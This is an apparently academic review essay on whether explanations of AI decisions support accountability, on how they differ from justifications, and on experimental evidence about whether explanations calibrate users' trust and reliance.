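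Changing the race field may not show whether race affects a decision, because a model that never receives a person's race or age may reconstruct it from shopping patterns or other data. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore want developers to collect protected characteristics, use them only for testing and check whether the model has built a substitute. Without a record of applicants' ages, for example, nobody can identify what stands in for age. This is harder in court cases, because the relevant factors may become clear only after the dispute has begun.

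They recommend that, for now, AI systems should have to explain their decisions wherever the law would require a person to. A lower standard would let decision-makers use software to avoid accountability, and a higher one could burden small companies or push developers towards models that are easier to explain but less accurate. AI systems have some advantages over people here. A doctor can give reasons months later without having planned to, but those reasons may be inaccurate. An AI system can reproduce its decision exactly, though only if its designers arranged to store the necessary data. It also feels no social pressure, so the usual reasons for not making juries explain their verdicts don't apply to it.

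The argument is convincing about who owes an explanation. If a bank manager must give reasons for refusing a loan, buying a scoring system shouldn't remove that duty. The claim that the two explanations are equivalent is less convincing, because a manager who cites income can go on to defend its relevance, while varying a model's inputs shows only that income affected the decision.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe two alternatives to explanation, statistical evidence and theoretical guarantees. Statistical evidence about a system's overall performance could show that an automated landing system has fewer safety incidents than human pilots, or that a lender approves more men than women when other factors are equal. However, it can't establish who was at fault in a particular decision. A theoretical guarantee is a proof that a system follows its specification, which is why people rely on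 encryption without needing an explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call such guarantees "a form of perfect accountability", but they are possible only when the problem can be fully specified in advance, and fair lending can't be. Explanation is most useful when the goals are unclear and the inputs may be wrong.

### Whether explanations shift the blame

In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) agree that responsible use of AI requires explanations, but argue that post hoc explanations could obscure who is answerable. On one philosophical view, to blame someone is to respond to the reasons they acted on, so a system that offers reasons may look like something one can blame. People also tend to overrate the abilities of systems that explain themselves, and to blame those they think could have prevented a harm.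 These tendencies could shift blame from the designers to the machine.

Blame could also shift to the decision subject. A counterfactual seems to give refused applicants control, so those who fail again may appear solely to blame. Lima and colleagues call this control false, since the advice may be impossible to follow and applicants have no say over the rule. Designers, who control the explanations, could deliberately encourage either shift. Lima and colleagues recommend interpretable models where possible and laws that fix each party's duties in advance.

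In 2022 this was an inference from earlier research on blame, and three of the same researchers soon tested part of it. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants. In the first, 209 people read that a company's AI system had rejected Taylor, a software developer, for a job. Some saw no explanation, some read that Taylor lacked experience, and some read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. All rated how much blame the system, its developer and the company deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6.

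The ordinary explanation made no detectable difference to how much blame the machine, the developer or the company received. The study therefore found neither the predicted shift of blame towards the machine nor the shift towards humans that supporters of explainable AI have hoped for. The sexist explanation raised blame for the developer and the company, but not significantly for the machine. A second study gave 406 people a similar case, in which a hospital system had classed a woman with heart attack symptoms as non-critical. The developer again received the most blame when the system gave the sexist reason, and this time the machine also received slightly more blame than when it gave an innocuous one.

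These results suggest that the content of an explanation matters more than its presence, and that revealing a forbidden reason can direct blame towards people. This supports treating explanations as evidence, although a real hiring system is very unlikely to disclose such a reason so plainly. The first study was only large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small shift. The researchers also didn't ask whether Taylor herself was to blame, so the worry about decision subjects remains untested. Blame is also only a first step towards accountability, because participants in an online survey have no power to make the people they blame answer for a decision.

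### Trust that rests on accountability

Trust and accountability can also support each other. In *Holding AI to Account*, Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) draw on their observations of how staff in breast cancer care came to rely on each other's judgments. In the British screening programme, two radiologists read each set of mammograms. The first compares two views of the breast, measures suspicious features, decides whether to recall the woman and writes a short comment. The second sees this comment and adds another, for example that a feature may be related to hormone treatment. If a patient's case goes to a team meeting, the responsible clinician gives the history, a radiologist shows the images and a pathologist reports on the tissue. Others can ask for clarification or more information before the clinician records a decision.

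Procter and colleagues conclude that trust in this setting depends on staff continually showing colleagues and the organisation that they are acting competently. They often use "accountable" to mean that colleagues can make sense of an action, which is weaker than Bovens's meaning because it need not involve consequences. But the team meetings they observed have most of the elements of his definition, with fellow professionals as the forum. The patient isn't part of that forum, and the meetings took place before the day's patients arrived.

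They also studied radiologists using a prototype that marked suspicious areas on mammograms without giving reasons, so the radiologists had to supply their own. One dismissed a whole row of markers as being "on innocent things", and another had learned from experience that the prototype often marked flaws near the edge of the film. The prototype brought no improvement in real-world settings and never went into use. Procter and colleagues attribute this partly to its lack of explanations. The prototype dates from the early 2000s and produced many false alarms, so poor accuracy may explain much of the failure. They reply that even an accurate system can perform worse on some kinds of lesion or get worse over time, and that staff will struggle to notice this without explanations.

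An explanation may support both trust and accountability by giving a radiologist something to defend in front of colleagues. But the radiologist then answers for the machine's output, and that discussion doesn't hold the company that built the system accountable.

### Who gains power from an explanation

Pamuk asks what each kind of explanation allows people to do, and to whom. A counterfactual explanation gives a person more power to get what they want, but it also gives the state more power over that person. Suppose a child protection agency told parents what they would have to do to get their child back, such as give up alcohol, get mental health treatment or move house. The parents would have little choice but to comply, even if they couldn't see how a given change related to the child's safety.

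Disclosing how a model works benefits the experts who can interpret the disclosure. Most people, including many officials, can't interpret a chart of SHAP values, so they depend on experts, who often come from the company that built the system. Those experts can then decide what everyone else hears about it.

One objection is that the parents already depended on the agency, so withholding the counterfactual would only leave them less informed. Pamuk accepts that correct counterfactuals give people more options, and that disclosure may be better than total secrecy. Her argument is stronger as a criticism of what these explanations leave out. They take the system's rules as given, whereas citizens need to know why the government chose this goal, how it weighed one kind of error against another, and which groups gained or lost. She wants officials to defend the whole system in public on these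 points, and to face protest, legislative scrutiny or dismissal if they can't.

Her main example is "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. The department uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and revokes the visas of those flagged. Within about six weeks, a reported 1,400 visas had been revoked. The students saw no evidence against them, and the government did not explain how it was using the tool. A counterfactual explanation might be that a student would have kept her visa if she had left out a certain phrase. Other students would learn which words to avoid, but nobody would examine the policy itself. Pamuk would rather ask how the developers defined support for terrorism, whose speech they trained the tool on, and how many wrongful revocations the government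 would accept to avoid missing one sympathiser.

Those answers would help the public judge the policy, but they might do little for a student whose visa the department revoked by mistake. She would need to know which of her posts the tool flagged and to get a hearing before someone with the power to restore her visa.

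## The difference between explaining a decision and justifying it

If the State Department told that student which post its tool had flagged, she would know how she came to lose her visa, but not whether the post was a good reason to revoke it. An explanation describes how a system reached an output, whereas a justification gives reasons showing that a decision was right or permissible under a stated standard. People ask for both with the word "why", so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

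### Persuading, explaining and justifying

A lender that gives reasons for a score may be doing any of three things. It may be persuading someone that the system reasons as they do. For example, a loan officer who sees income and debt at the top of a list may think that she would have looked at the same things, and accept the score. Persuasion succeeds if she believes this, whether or not the list is accurate. (How often explanations persuade people who should have stayed doubtful is a matter for experiments.)

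A lender may be explaining how the system reached its output, or justifying that output. An explanation succeeds only if it is faithful to that process, and a faithful explanation may strike the loan officer as odd. A justification needs a standard, true facts about the applicant, and an argument connecting the facts to the standard.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between motivating reasons, the considerations a person acts on, and normative reasons, the facts that count for or against an action. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of someone who eats spinach because they mistakenly believe it is a good source of iron. The belief explains the choice but doesn't count in favour of it, because the belief is false. A scoring model presumably has no such beliefs, so Baum and colleagues use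 "motivating reason" loosely, for information that played a certain role in producing the output.

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, define an explanation as an account of what actually happened in the decision process, and a justification as reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to the person who receives it. They deny that a justification must refer to an outside norm such as a law. A strength of this definition is that it treats the refused applicant as someone the lender has to convince. But it also brings justification uncomfortably close to persuasion, since a lender might satisfy it by finding words the applicant will accept.

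Tajouri and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking for reasons that people could endorse after proper deliberation, even when the decision goes against them. For accountability, though, a stated standard seems the safer test, because a court has to decide whether a refusal was lawful regardless of how the applicant feels about it.

### A faithful explanation of a wrong decision

The lender in the earlier example refused an applicant who needed a score of 60 and got 50 (40, plus a recorded income of 30, minus a recorded debt of 20). Suppose she owes only 8, and the other 12 in her file is someone else's loan. Her correct score is 40 + 30 − 8 = 62, so the lender should have approved her loan under its own rule.

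The lender sends her the Shapley values, −20 for income and −10 for debt. Both accurately describe how the formula scored her using the recorded debt, but that record is wrong. Her actual debt is 8, which is 2 below the average and would have raised her score by 2. She can't tell from "debt: −10" that the record is wrong, and she may well conclude that the lender thinks 8 is a lot to owe.

Some wordings would help her more. If the lender writes that "10 less debt would have been enough", she might start paying off the little she owes. If it writes that "a debt of 10 or less would have been enough", she should notice at once that something is wrong, because her debt is already that low. Both sentences describe the same counterfactual, and both are faithful. To find the error, she has to compare the lender's records with her own, and an explanation helps only if it happens to include the recorded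 amount or enough information to work it out.

An explanation can also be unfaithful when the decision is right. The table below shows each combination of a faithful or unfaithful explanation with a right or wrong decision. A decision is right here if it follows the lender's rule, which we assume for now is acceptable. In the unfaithful cases, the lender blames the applicant's short time in her job, which the formula doesn't use.

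| | Justified refusal (she owes 20) | Unjustified refusal (she owes 8) |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful explanation** (income and debt) | She learns the real grounds, and the refusal follows the rule | She receives exactly the same letter, but the lender owed her the loan |
| **Unfaithful explanation** (time in job) | She learns a false reason for a correct refusal | She learns a false reason, and the wrong debt stays on file |

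With a faithful explanation, the applicant gets the same letter whether she owes 20 or 8, so nobody could tell from the letter alone whether the refusal was right. The false reason doesn't make a correct refusal wrong, but if the debt figure is wrong, it may lead her to prove that her job is steady instead of disputing the figure. The explanation could be persuasive in all four cases, and the false reason might even be more convincing than the true one, because many people expect lenders to care about job security.

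The rule behind a decision may be at fault, as well as the data. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a simple, transparent formula for ranking patients who need an organ. It weighs legitimate factors properly, but it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Patients could understand this formula perfectly and still have no reason to accept it.

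### Why an explanation alone is not enough

These cases support a general argument against relying on explainable AI for accountability:

1. Accountability needs reasons that a forum can test against a standard.
2. A post hoc explanation shows, at best, which inputs moved the output.
3. Knowing which inputs moved the output does not settle whether the data were true or the criteria permissible.

A post hoc explanation alone is therefore not enough for accountability. It may not even be faithful to how the system reached its decision, and researchers have to test for this separately. It might still be useful, or even necessary, alongside other things.

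Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation &lt; Justification*, define accountability much as Bovens does. A king who fears a revolt may govern better, but by their definition he isn't accountable, because he owes his subjects no account of his decisions.

The example of a car crash that leaves the driver paralysed illustrates the gap between explanation and justification. An investigator's report describes the forces that loosened a wheel and the molecules that broke on impact. The report may all be true, but the driver wants Ford to justify how a wheel came off a car it had serviced the month before.

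Gillis and Simons think that explanations of machine-learning models often leave out what matters, which is why the rules are what they are. They cite a 2018 article by Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, for this point. If Facebook let users change their recorded gender, state or reading habits and watch their News Feed change, a user might discover that he sees certain posts because he is a white man from Wisconsin who likes cats. He wouldn't learn why Facebook chose engagement as a main measure for ranking posts, and he might feel that he no longer needed to ask.

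They conclude that institutions should justify their design choices mainly to regulators that have the information, resources and powers to respond, since individuals struggle with even simple disclosures. This is convincing when the issue is the lender's formula or pass mark. It would do little for the applicant with the wrong debt, because a regulator could find the lender's rule reasonable without opening her file. She needs the lender to justify refusing her.

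Current explanation methods show only which inputs affected the output, and Baum and colleagues want developers to build methods that give reasons. In their example, a human resources manager called Herbert uses a system that recommends candidates. He puts an applicant called April in his top three because of her work experience, her grades from Yale and her knowledge of a foreign language. The system, which a trustworthy watchdog has accredited, leaves her out.

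The system may be biased against women of colour, or it may have found that people with April's combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. If Herbert can't tell which, his decision will be arbitrary whether he follows the system or overrules it. If the system gave him the main considerations it relied on, he could weigh them against his own.

This would be an improvement in the loan case too. Someone who reads "we refused because you owe 20" can easily check what she owes and dispute the claim. But Baum and colleagues insist that such reasons must be the ones the system relied on, so the reasons still describe what led to the output. Reason-giving explanations would make it easier for people to justify or reject a recommendation, but people would still have to do that themselves. Herbert must decide whether April is likely to leave early and whether that is a fair ground for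 turning her down.

Baum and colleagues want someone to bear moral responsibility for each serious decision, and they assign it to the person who makes the decision with the system's help. A drawback is that this may shield the system's developer from blame. Baum and colleagues respond that companies can share the blame when they could and should have done more to prevent harm.

Causal information can sometimes show that a decision was wrong, so the third premise is too strong as it stands. If the law forbids using race, evidence that a model used race may be enough to show this. In another version of the hiring case, the system marks April down because she is a Black woman, and Herbert follows its advice without knowing this. Baum and colleagues hold that he is responsible for rejecting her but not for discriminating against her, because he was in no position to know that he was doing so.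 An explanation that revealed why the system marked her down would remove that excuse.

The evidence is weaker when the system uses substitutes for race, such as April's college, hobbies and zip code. Herbert might recognise a historically Black college or a mostly Black neighbourhood, become suspicious and check how the system rates similar candidates. Someone without that knowledge might notice nothing. Baum and colleagues accept that explanations make this kind of discovery easier but can't guarantee it.

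Babic and colleagues use the red sports car example to argue that understanding an algorithm isn't sufficient for trusting it. The example also supports the same objection, because patients can object to the penalty only if they know about it, and they know about it because the formula is transparent.

Causal information can reveal that a decision rested on a forbidden ground, but it can't show that the data were true. When people disagree about how much weight a permitted input deserves, it only clarifies what they disagree about. An explanation that contains nothing improper also proves little, as Wachter and colleagues noted of counterfactuals. Explanations therefore help a forum expose bad decisions more than they help it vindicate good ones, and an explanation alone is not enough to justify a decision.

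### Whether a justification needs an explanation

Babic and colleagues go much further, arguing that people can trust a reliable system without understanding it, provided there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes benefits and harms. People trust paracetamol, for example, because they rely on clinical trials and the institutions that approve drugs, even though scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues regard methods like LIME and SHAP as after-the-fact rationalisations that are meant to reveal what led a model to its output but usually fail to.

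Their main example is Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in a queue for kidneys. To justify his place, people would compare him with other patients on need, chance of a successful transplant and expected years of healthy life. They might also insist that race and religion play no part. Suppose the queue has 50 young, healthy Black patients and 50 older, sicker white patients, all the white patients come first, and Tom is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify his position, although they allow that a random draw might have some claim to fairness. People can reason about all of this without a chart of the inputs that moved his score.

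In *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu consider a medical system in which a black-box model makes a recommendation and a second algorithm then produces a medical justification for it.

A justification can help a doctor even if it doesn't explain how a model reached its decision. Suppose a model recommends against an operation, and the input that most influenced it was the patient's number of previous hospital stays. That tells the doctor very little about whether the operation would be a mistake. A second program might report that recovery would take most of the time the patient has left, which he badly wants to spend at home. If both claims are true, they are good reasons against the operation, even though neither played any part in the first model's calculation. The doctor can check them and perhaps realise that she had overlooked something.

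However, the second program's task is to defend whatever the first one recommends. It may produce an equally fluent argument when the recommendation is wrong, and a busy doctor may not spot the flaw. Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate justifications at all, at least for now, because facts alone can't determine which ethical principle should take priority. (Savulescu is an author of both works.)

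The more serious objection is that a justification without a faithful explanation may be a pretext. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company whose system rejects every job applicant from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires locally to support the economy and strengthen community ties. A forum that considered only these respectable aims might accept them, but the real purpose could be to keep out applicants from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas.

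The same problem affects one form of justification that Tajouri and colleagues allow. An organisation that explains a system by reference to a norm must name one that actually influenced the design, but to justify the system it may cite a norm that played no part, as long as the system complies with it. This is harmless if the only question is whether the system complies, but not if the question is why the company chose a filter that happens to exclude certain people.

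In defence of justification, auditors can catch pretexts by comparing cases. If a lender tells one applicant that a debt of 20 is too high but lends to another with the same income and debt, its reasons are inconsistent. However, this check requires access to many decisions, which a single applicant doesn't have. It also misses bad rules that a company applies consistently, such as the neighbourhood filter, which treats every address the same way.

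Babic and colleagues' own example suggests that justification sometimes needs causal information. During a flu outbreak, a health service decides to treat the sickest patients, and it turns out to refuse Black patients four times as often as white patients. The policy may still be defensible if the white patients are sicker on average, but it may not be if the service's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. Judging whether the policy is justified therefore requires finding out why the disparity arose. That is an explanation of how the decisions came about, even if it doesn't involve a feature attribution.

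How much explanation a justification needs seems to depend on the standard the decision must meet. Some standards concern only the result. Anyone with the formula and the applicant's true debt can work out that the lender should have approved her, without knowing how its software arrived at 50. Other standards, such as a ban on deciding by race, concern the grounds of a decision. An organisation can't show that it met those without evidence of what influenced the output. This also means that the argument's first premise, that accountability needs testable reasons, is slightly too weak. Where the grounds matter, the forum must also be able to test whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

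### Do people meet this standard?

People often work out their reasons after they have decided. It may therefore seem unfair to demand that an AI system's reasons match its calculations when we can't make the same check on a bank manager. Babic and colleagues illustrate this with an American appeals court, where the appeal judge examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether there were legal errors. She doesn't try to discover what moved the trial judge, who may not know either. A trial judge who used to be a prosecutor, for example, might favour the police without realising it. If the legal system can work without knowing what moves its judges, perhaps it can also work with AI systems whose calculations are hidden.

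This objection applies to the demand for faithful explanations but not to the demand for justification. The appeal judge still insists on reasons she can test against the law. A lender that says only "the model gave you 50" offers less than a trial judge does in a written opinion.

Courts don't always ignore the real reasons, either. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. In discrimination cases, the decision-maker's motive is often the central question. If Herbert knowingly turned April down because of her race, he couldn't make the decision lawful by finding a gap in her work history afterwards.

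Explaining and justifying a decision also differ in what follows for the next case. A manager who says that a debt of 20 is too high has given a general reason, and colleagues can hold her to it when the next applicant owes 20. An attribution for one applicant doesn't imply anything about a complicated model's output for another.

A demand for more evidence from machines can also be fair when the evidence is easier to get. An investigator can rerun a stored model with the applicant's debt or race changed, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggested, but can't rerun a manager's decision that way. This does not justify an impossible standard. If a hospital would accept a doctor's sound medical reasons without asking how she arrived at them, it seems inconsistent to reject the same reasons merely because software drafted them. The objection refutes the view that a reason is worthless because it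 came after the decision, but a lender must still show that its reasons are true, relevant and, where the grounds for a decision matter legally, the ones it actually acted on.

### Justification in practice

Designers have given much less thought to presenting justifications than explanations. In their position paper *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue that decision subjects need to know a system's purpose and values as well as how it works. People tend to treat even simple systems as if they had intentions, and to see them as expressing the aims of the institution that uses them. They therefore ask whether a decision was right, which a list of weighted inputs doesn't answer.

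Kolářová and Schmude propose four principles for designing justifications. A justification should be:

- normative, setting out the values and aims behind the system;
- argumentative, including more than one point of view;
- challengeable, inviting opposition instead of claiming authority;
- relational, suited to the relationship between the organisation and the person it addresses.

They sketch two examples for a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong classification could harm jobseekers. The other lists the ethical principles that the agency said had guided the system's development.

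A jobseeker could use the arguments about misclassification to ask for a review. The list of principles is less helpful, since an institution can publish excellent principles and ignore them. Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the system meets the principles in practice, and that sheet would have to contain most of the evidence. They warn that justifications not grounded in explanations can satisfy readers while revealing nothing true about a system that discriminates. They also think institutions rather than individuals should be mainly responsible for checking whether decisions are legitimate.

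Justifications can serve trust and adoption too. Kolářová and Schmude see a benefit in people accepting unfavourable decisions more easily, which they may do if they agree with the institution's goals. They describe an earlier project in which people affected by a system for distributing donated food helped choose its priorities, such as income and travel time. Participants became more willing to accept decisions that sent food elsewhere. They had good reason to, because they had some say over the rule. A company might get a similar response by writing people a moving statement of its values, without giving them any say. Babic and colleagues mention the risk that justifications become an opiate that placates people and suppresses criticism, and say that an organisation with no better purpose for them should reconsider giving them.

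They suggest requiring justifications mainly for decisions that are sensitive or that allocate something scarce, such as medical care. For less serious decisions, people might have to apply for a justification. Having to state a reason gives others something to criticise, and it may also make the decision-maker stop and think. These benefits don't depend on satisfying the person affected by the decision.

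The practical difficulties are clearer in French university admissions, which Tajouri and colleagues examine. Since 2018, a national platform called Parcoursup has matched school leavers with courses using a well-known algorithm and each university's own criteria. Rejected candidates often receive standard replies. A course head may get 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons in a short period, and a regional appeals body handles about 23,000 appeals a year.

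Tajouri and colleagues analyse the replies using four kinds of explanation and justification. An organisation can appeal to technical soundness, to legal or moral norms, to its own motives and values, or to an open exchange of arguments. They find that all four fail in the French case:

| What the organisation appeals to | What French applicants receive | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Technical soundness | Help with how the platform works | Advice on which courses and universities to choose |
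| Norms | Assurance that the system is legal | Recognition that good students deserve the place they want |
| Motives and values | Praise for efficient matching, and standard replies | Evidence that someone considered their merits |
| Exchange of arguments | Little or no dialogue | A chance to make their case to the people running the course |

However, applicants' dissatisfaction does not prove that the decisions lacked justification. A popular course must refuse some very good students, and a refused student may reject a sound reason. Tajouri and colleagues count that rejection as a failure because they define success partly by whether recipients accept the reasons. A court would instead ask whether the university had lawful criteria and applied them correctly. The case study also draws mainly on a book about Parcoursup appeals and on surveys, and does not test whether better justifications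 would change anyone's mind. In a 2019 survey, a substantial minority of students (27%) called the platform unfair.

Tajouri and colleagues favour dialogue between applicants and universities, although they recognise that universities are short of staff. Dialogue would let an applicant correct a mistaken record or point to something the university had overlooked, but only if the university were candid.

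Admissions to master's degrees, which use a separate platform, show why. According to a book that Tajouri and colleagues cite, regulations prohibit selecting these students by grades, but the director of one law programme said that selection depends on grades in practice. The platform then records refused candidates as "satisfactory" and successful ones as "excellent". A refused candidate could spend an hour discussing her motivation and internships with the programme director without learning that she was refused because of her grades, or that she might have grounds for an appeal.

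## Whether explanations lead users to trust AI when they should

Explanations can lead people to trust a faulty AI system. Researchers have tested this mainly by giving people advice from an AI system, with or without an explanation, and letting them make the final decision. In most of these experiments, explanations make people a little more willing to follow the advice, whether or not it is right. Explanations help people reject bad advice mainly when they make the mistake easy to see.

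### Warranted trust

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) define trust as believing that a model will keep to a "contract" and accepting the risk that it might not. The contract is whatever the person expects of the model, such as accuracy or equal treatment of different races. A loan officer might trust a score to predict default without trusting it to treat men and women alike.

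A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, and a user's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a company builds a good model and gives it an attractive interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse, so that trust is unwarranted even though the model is trustworthy. Distrust can also be warranted, and Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful when it makes people distrust a bad model.

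Under this definition, researchers can test how much trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust a model, changing how reliable it actually is (for example by handicapping it), and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Most experiments use a simpler version, in which researchers give people some right advice and some wrong advice and check whether they can tell the difference.

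Trust can be warranted without an explanation. Jacovi and colleagues compare trusting a doctor because she cites respectable studies with trusting her because she has a long record of correct diagnoses. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that the record is what matters, and that someone who can run a model as often as they like and see how it behaves has all they need to decide whether to trust it. This is convincing for a bank that can test a model on thousands of old loans, but less helpful to a loan officer who needs to know whether the model is wrong about the applicant in front of her.

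### Trust, reliance and accuracy

People's answers to a questionnaire about trust may not match what they do, so researchers also measure reliance (how often people follow the AI's advice) and overreliance (accepting advice that is wrong). *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, warns that clinicians' reliance can change even when their stated confidence doesn't. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found only five studies that measured all three of clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance.

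Performance can mislead too. Suppose the question has two possible answers and the AI is right in a share p of cases. If a person follows a share a of the right advice and a share b of the wrong advice, the person's accuracy is

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

because rejecting wrong advice on a two-way question gives the right answer. Now suppose that an explanation makes people follow 10 percentage points more of all advice, right and wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, their accuracy rises by 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points, although they have become no better at spotting mistakes. If the AI is right only 40% of the time, the same change lowers their accuracy by 2 points.

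*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed early experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions. The AI alone had nearly always done better than the person and the AI together, so anything that made people defer to the AI would have raised their scores. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

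### What explanations do to stated trust

Even an empty explanation may raise users' stated trust. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) takes its idea from an older experiment at a library photocopier. A researcher asked to go first, giving either no reason, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one (she was in a rush). For small requests, 60% of people agreed when she gave no reason, 93% when she gave the empty reason and 94% when she gave the real one.

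Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother with a mock-up of a diet app. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Only 2 of the 10 people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 of those who saw empty explanations and all 10 who saw real ones. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the instructions said the mother liked salad least. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but 4 people in each of the other groups did.

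This result is only suggestive because each group had just ten people, all from an IT background. The stakes were also low, and Jacovi and colleagues argue that an experiment can't measure trust unless the participant risks something. Eiband and colleagues usefully conclude that later studies should compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the content made the difference.

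Across many studies, the link between explanation and trust is weak. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2, which means explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. Results varied widely between studies, so the average may not describe any particular system well. Two thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires, so the correlation roughly indicates whether explanations make people feel more trusting, but it doesn't show whether the systems deserved that trust.

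Newer work often has the same limitation. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), participants' average trust score was 3.99 with full explanations and 3.41 with none. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts explaining an AI system's decisions, with or without text written by a language model. Participants trusted the AI more with the text and felt they understood its decisions better. Statistically, the gain in felt understanding accounted for nearly all of the gain in trust. But these ratings can't show whether people actually understood the system, so the added trust may not have been justified. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much of the earlier research asks only whether explanations increase trust, usefulness or satisfaction.

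### Whether people follow the right advice

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiment so that participants would have to do more than defer to the AI. They chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate: judging whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The research involved 1,626 people. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument.

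People did better when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews, they scored 89%, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. Explanations added no measurable improvement, and people who saw the AI's answer with the words that most influenced it highlighted scored 88%. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer improved people's decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that a person had written or selected, in case the computer-generated ones were poor, but these did not significantly improve accuracy either.

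Professionals might do better than the online workers who usually take part in such experiments. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 clinicians in American hospitals, in a trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions, some from an ordinary model and some from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image explanations.

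| | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

This experiment comes close to the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose, because it varied how reliable the advice was. Clinicians should have reduced their reliance on the biased model enough to protect their patients, but they didn't. The improvement of about two points with explanations could be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a benefit of up to seven points.

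Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that clinicians had trouble spotting the model's bias even though the explanations showed it relying on irrelevant information. Jabbour attributes the failure, in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, to the need for clinicians to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A doctor may know a great deal about lungs without knowing what a highlighted patch indicates about a model.

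Language models can replace the highlighted patch with fluent prose, which removes some of that difficulty but so far doesn't seem to have solved the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. Some saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation it had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

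Accuracy was about the same in every group. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and further analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Extreme persuasion didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. About 30% of participants who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw either kind of persuasive explanation, though this difference could be due to chance.

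GPT-4o is now an old model. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and did not expect substantially different results, though they haven't repeated the experiment. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found slightly more encouraging results with a later model, GPT-5.1. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, they asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. The AI's advice was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants saw a written explanation, and some also saw two separate verdicts from the AI, one based only on photographs of the car and one based only on its specifications.

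The table gives the share of all decisions that fell into each category:

| | Advice only | With explanation | With explanations and separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 50.8% | 53.9% | 58.0% |
| Rejected right advice | 24.2% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| Followed wrong advice | 14.1% | 15.0% | 16.1% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 10.9% | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| **Right decisions in total** | 61.8% | 63.9% | 66.9% |

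On average, explanations raised accuracy by about three percentage points, a borderline significant result on the usual two-sided test. With explanations, people followed more of the right advice (74.6%, compared with 69.9% without them) but rejected no more of the wrong advice (37.7%, compared with 40.0%). As in the earlier formula, people scored better because they agreed with the AI more often and it was usually right.

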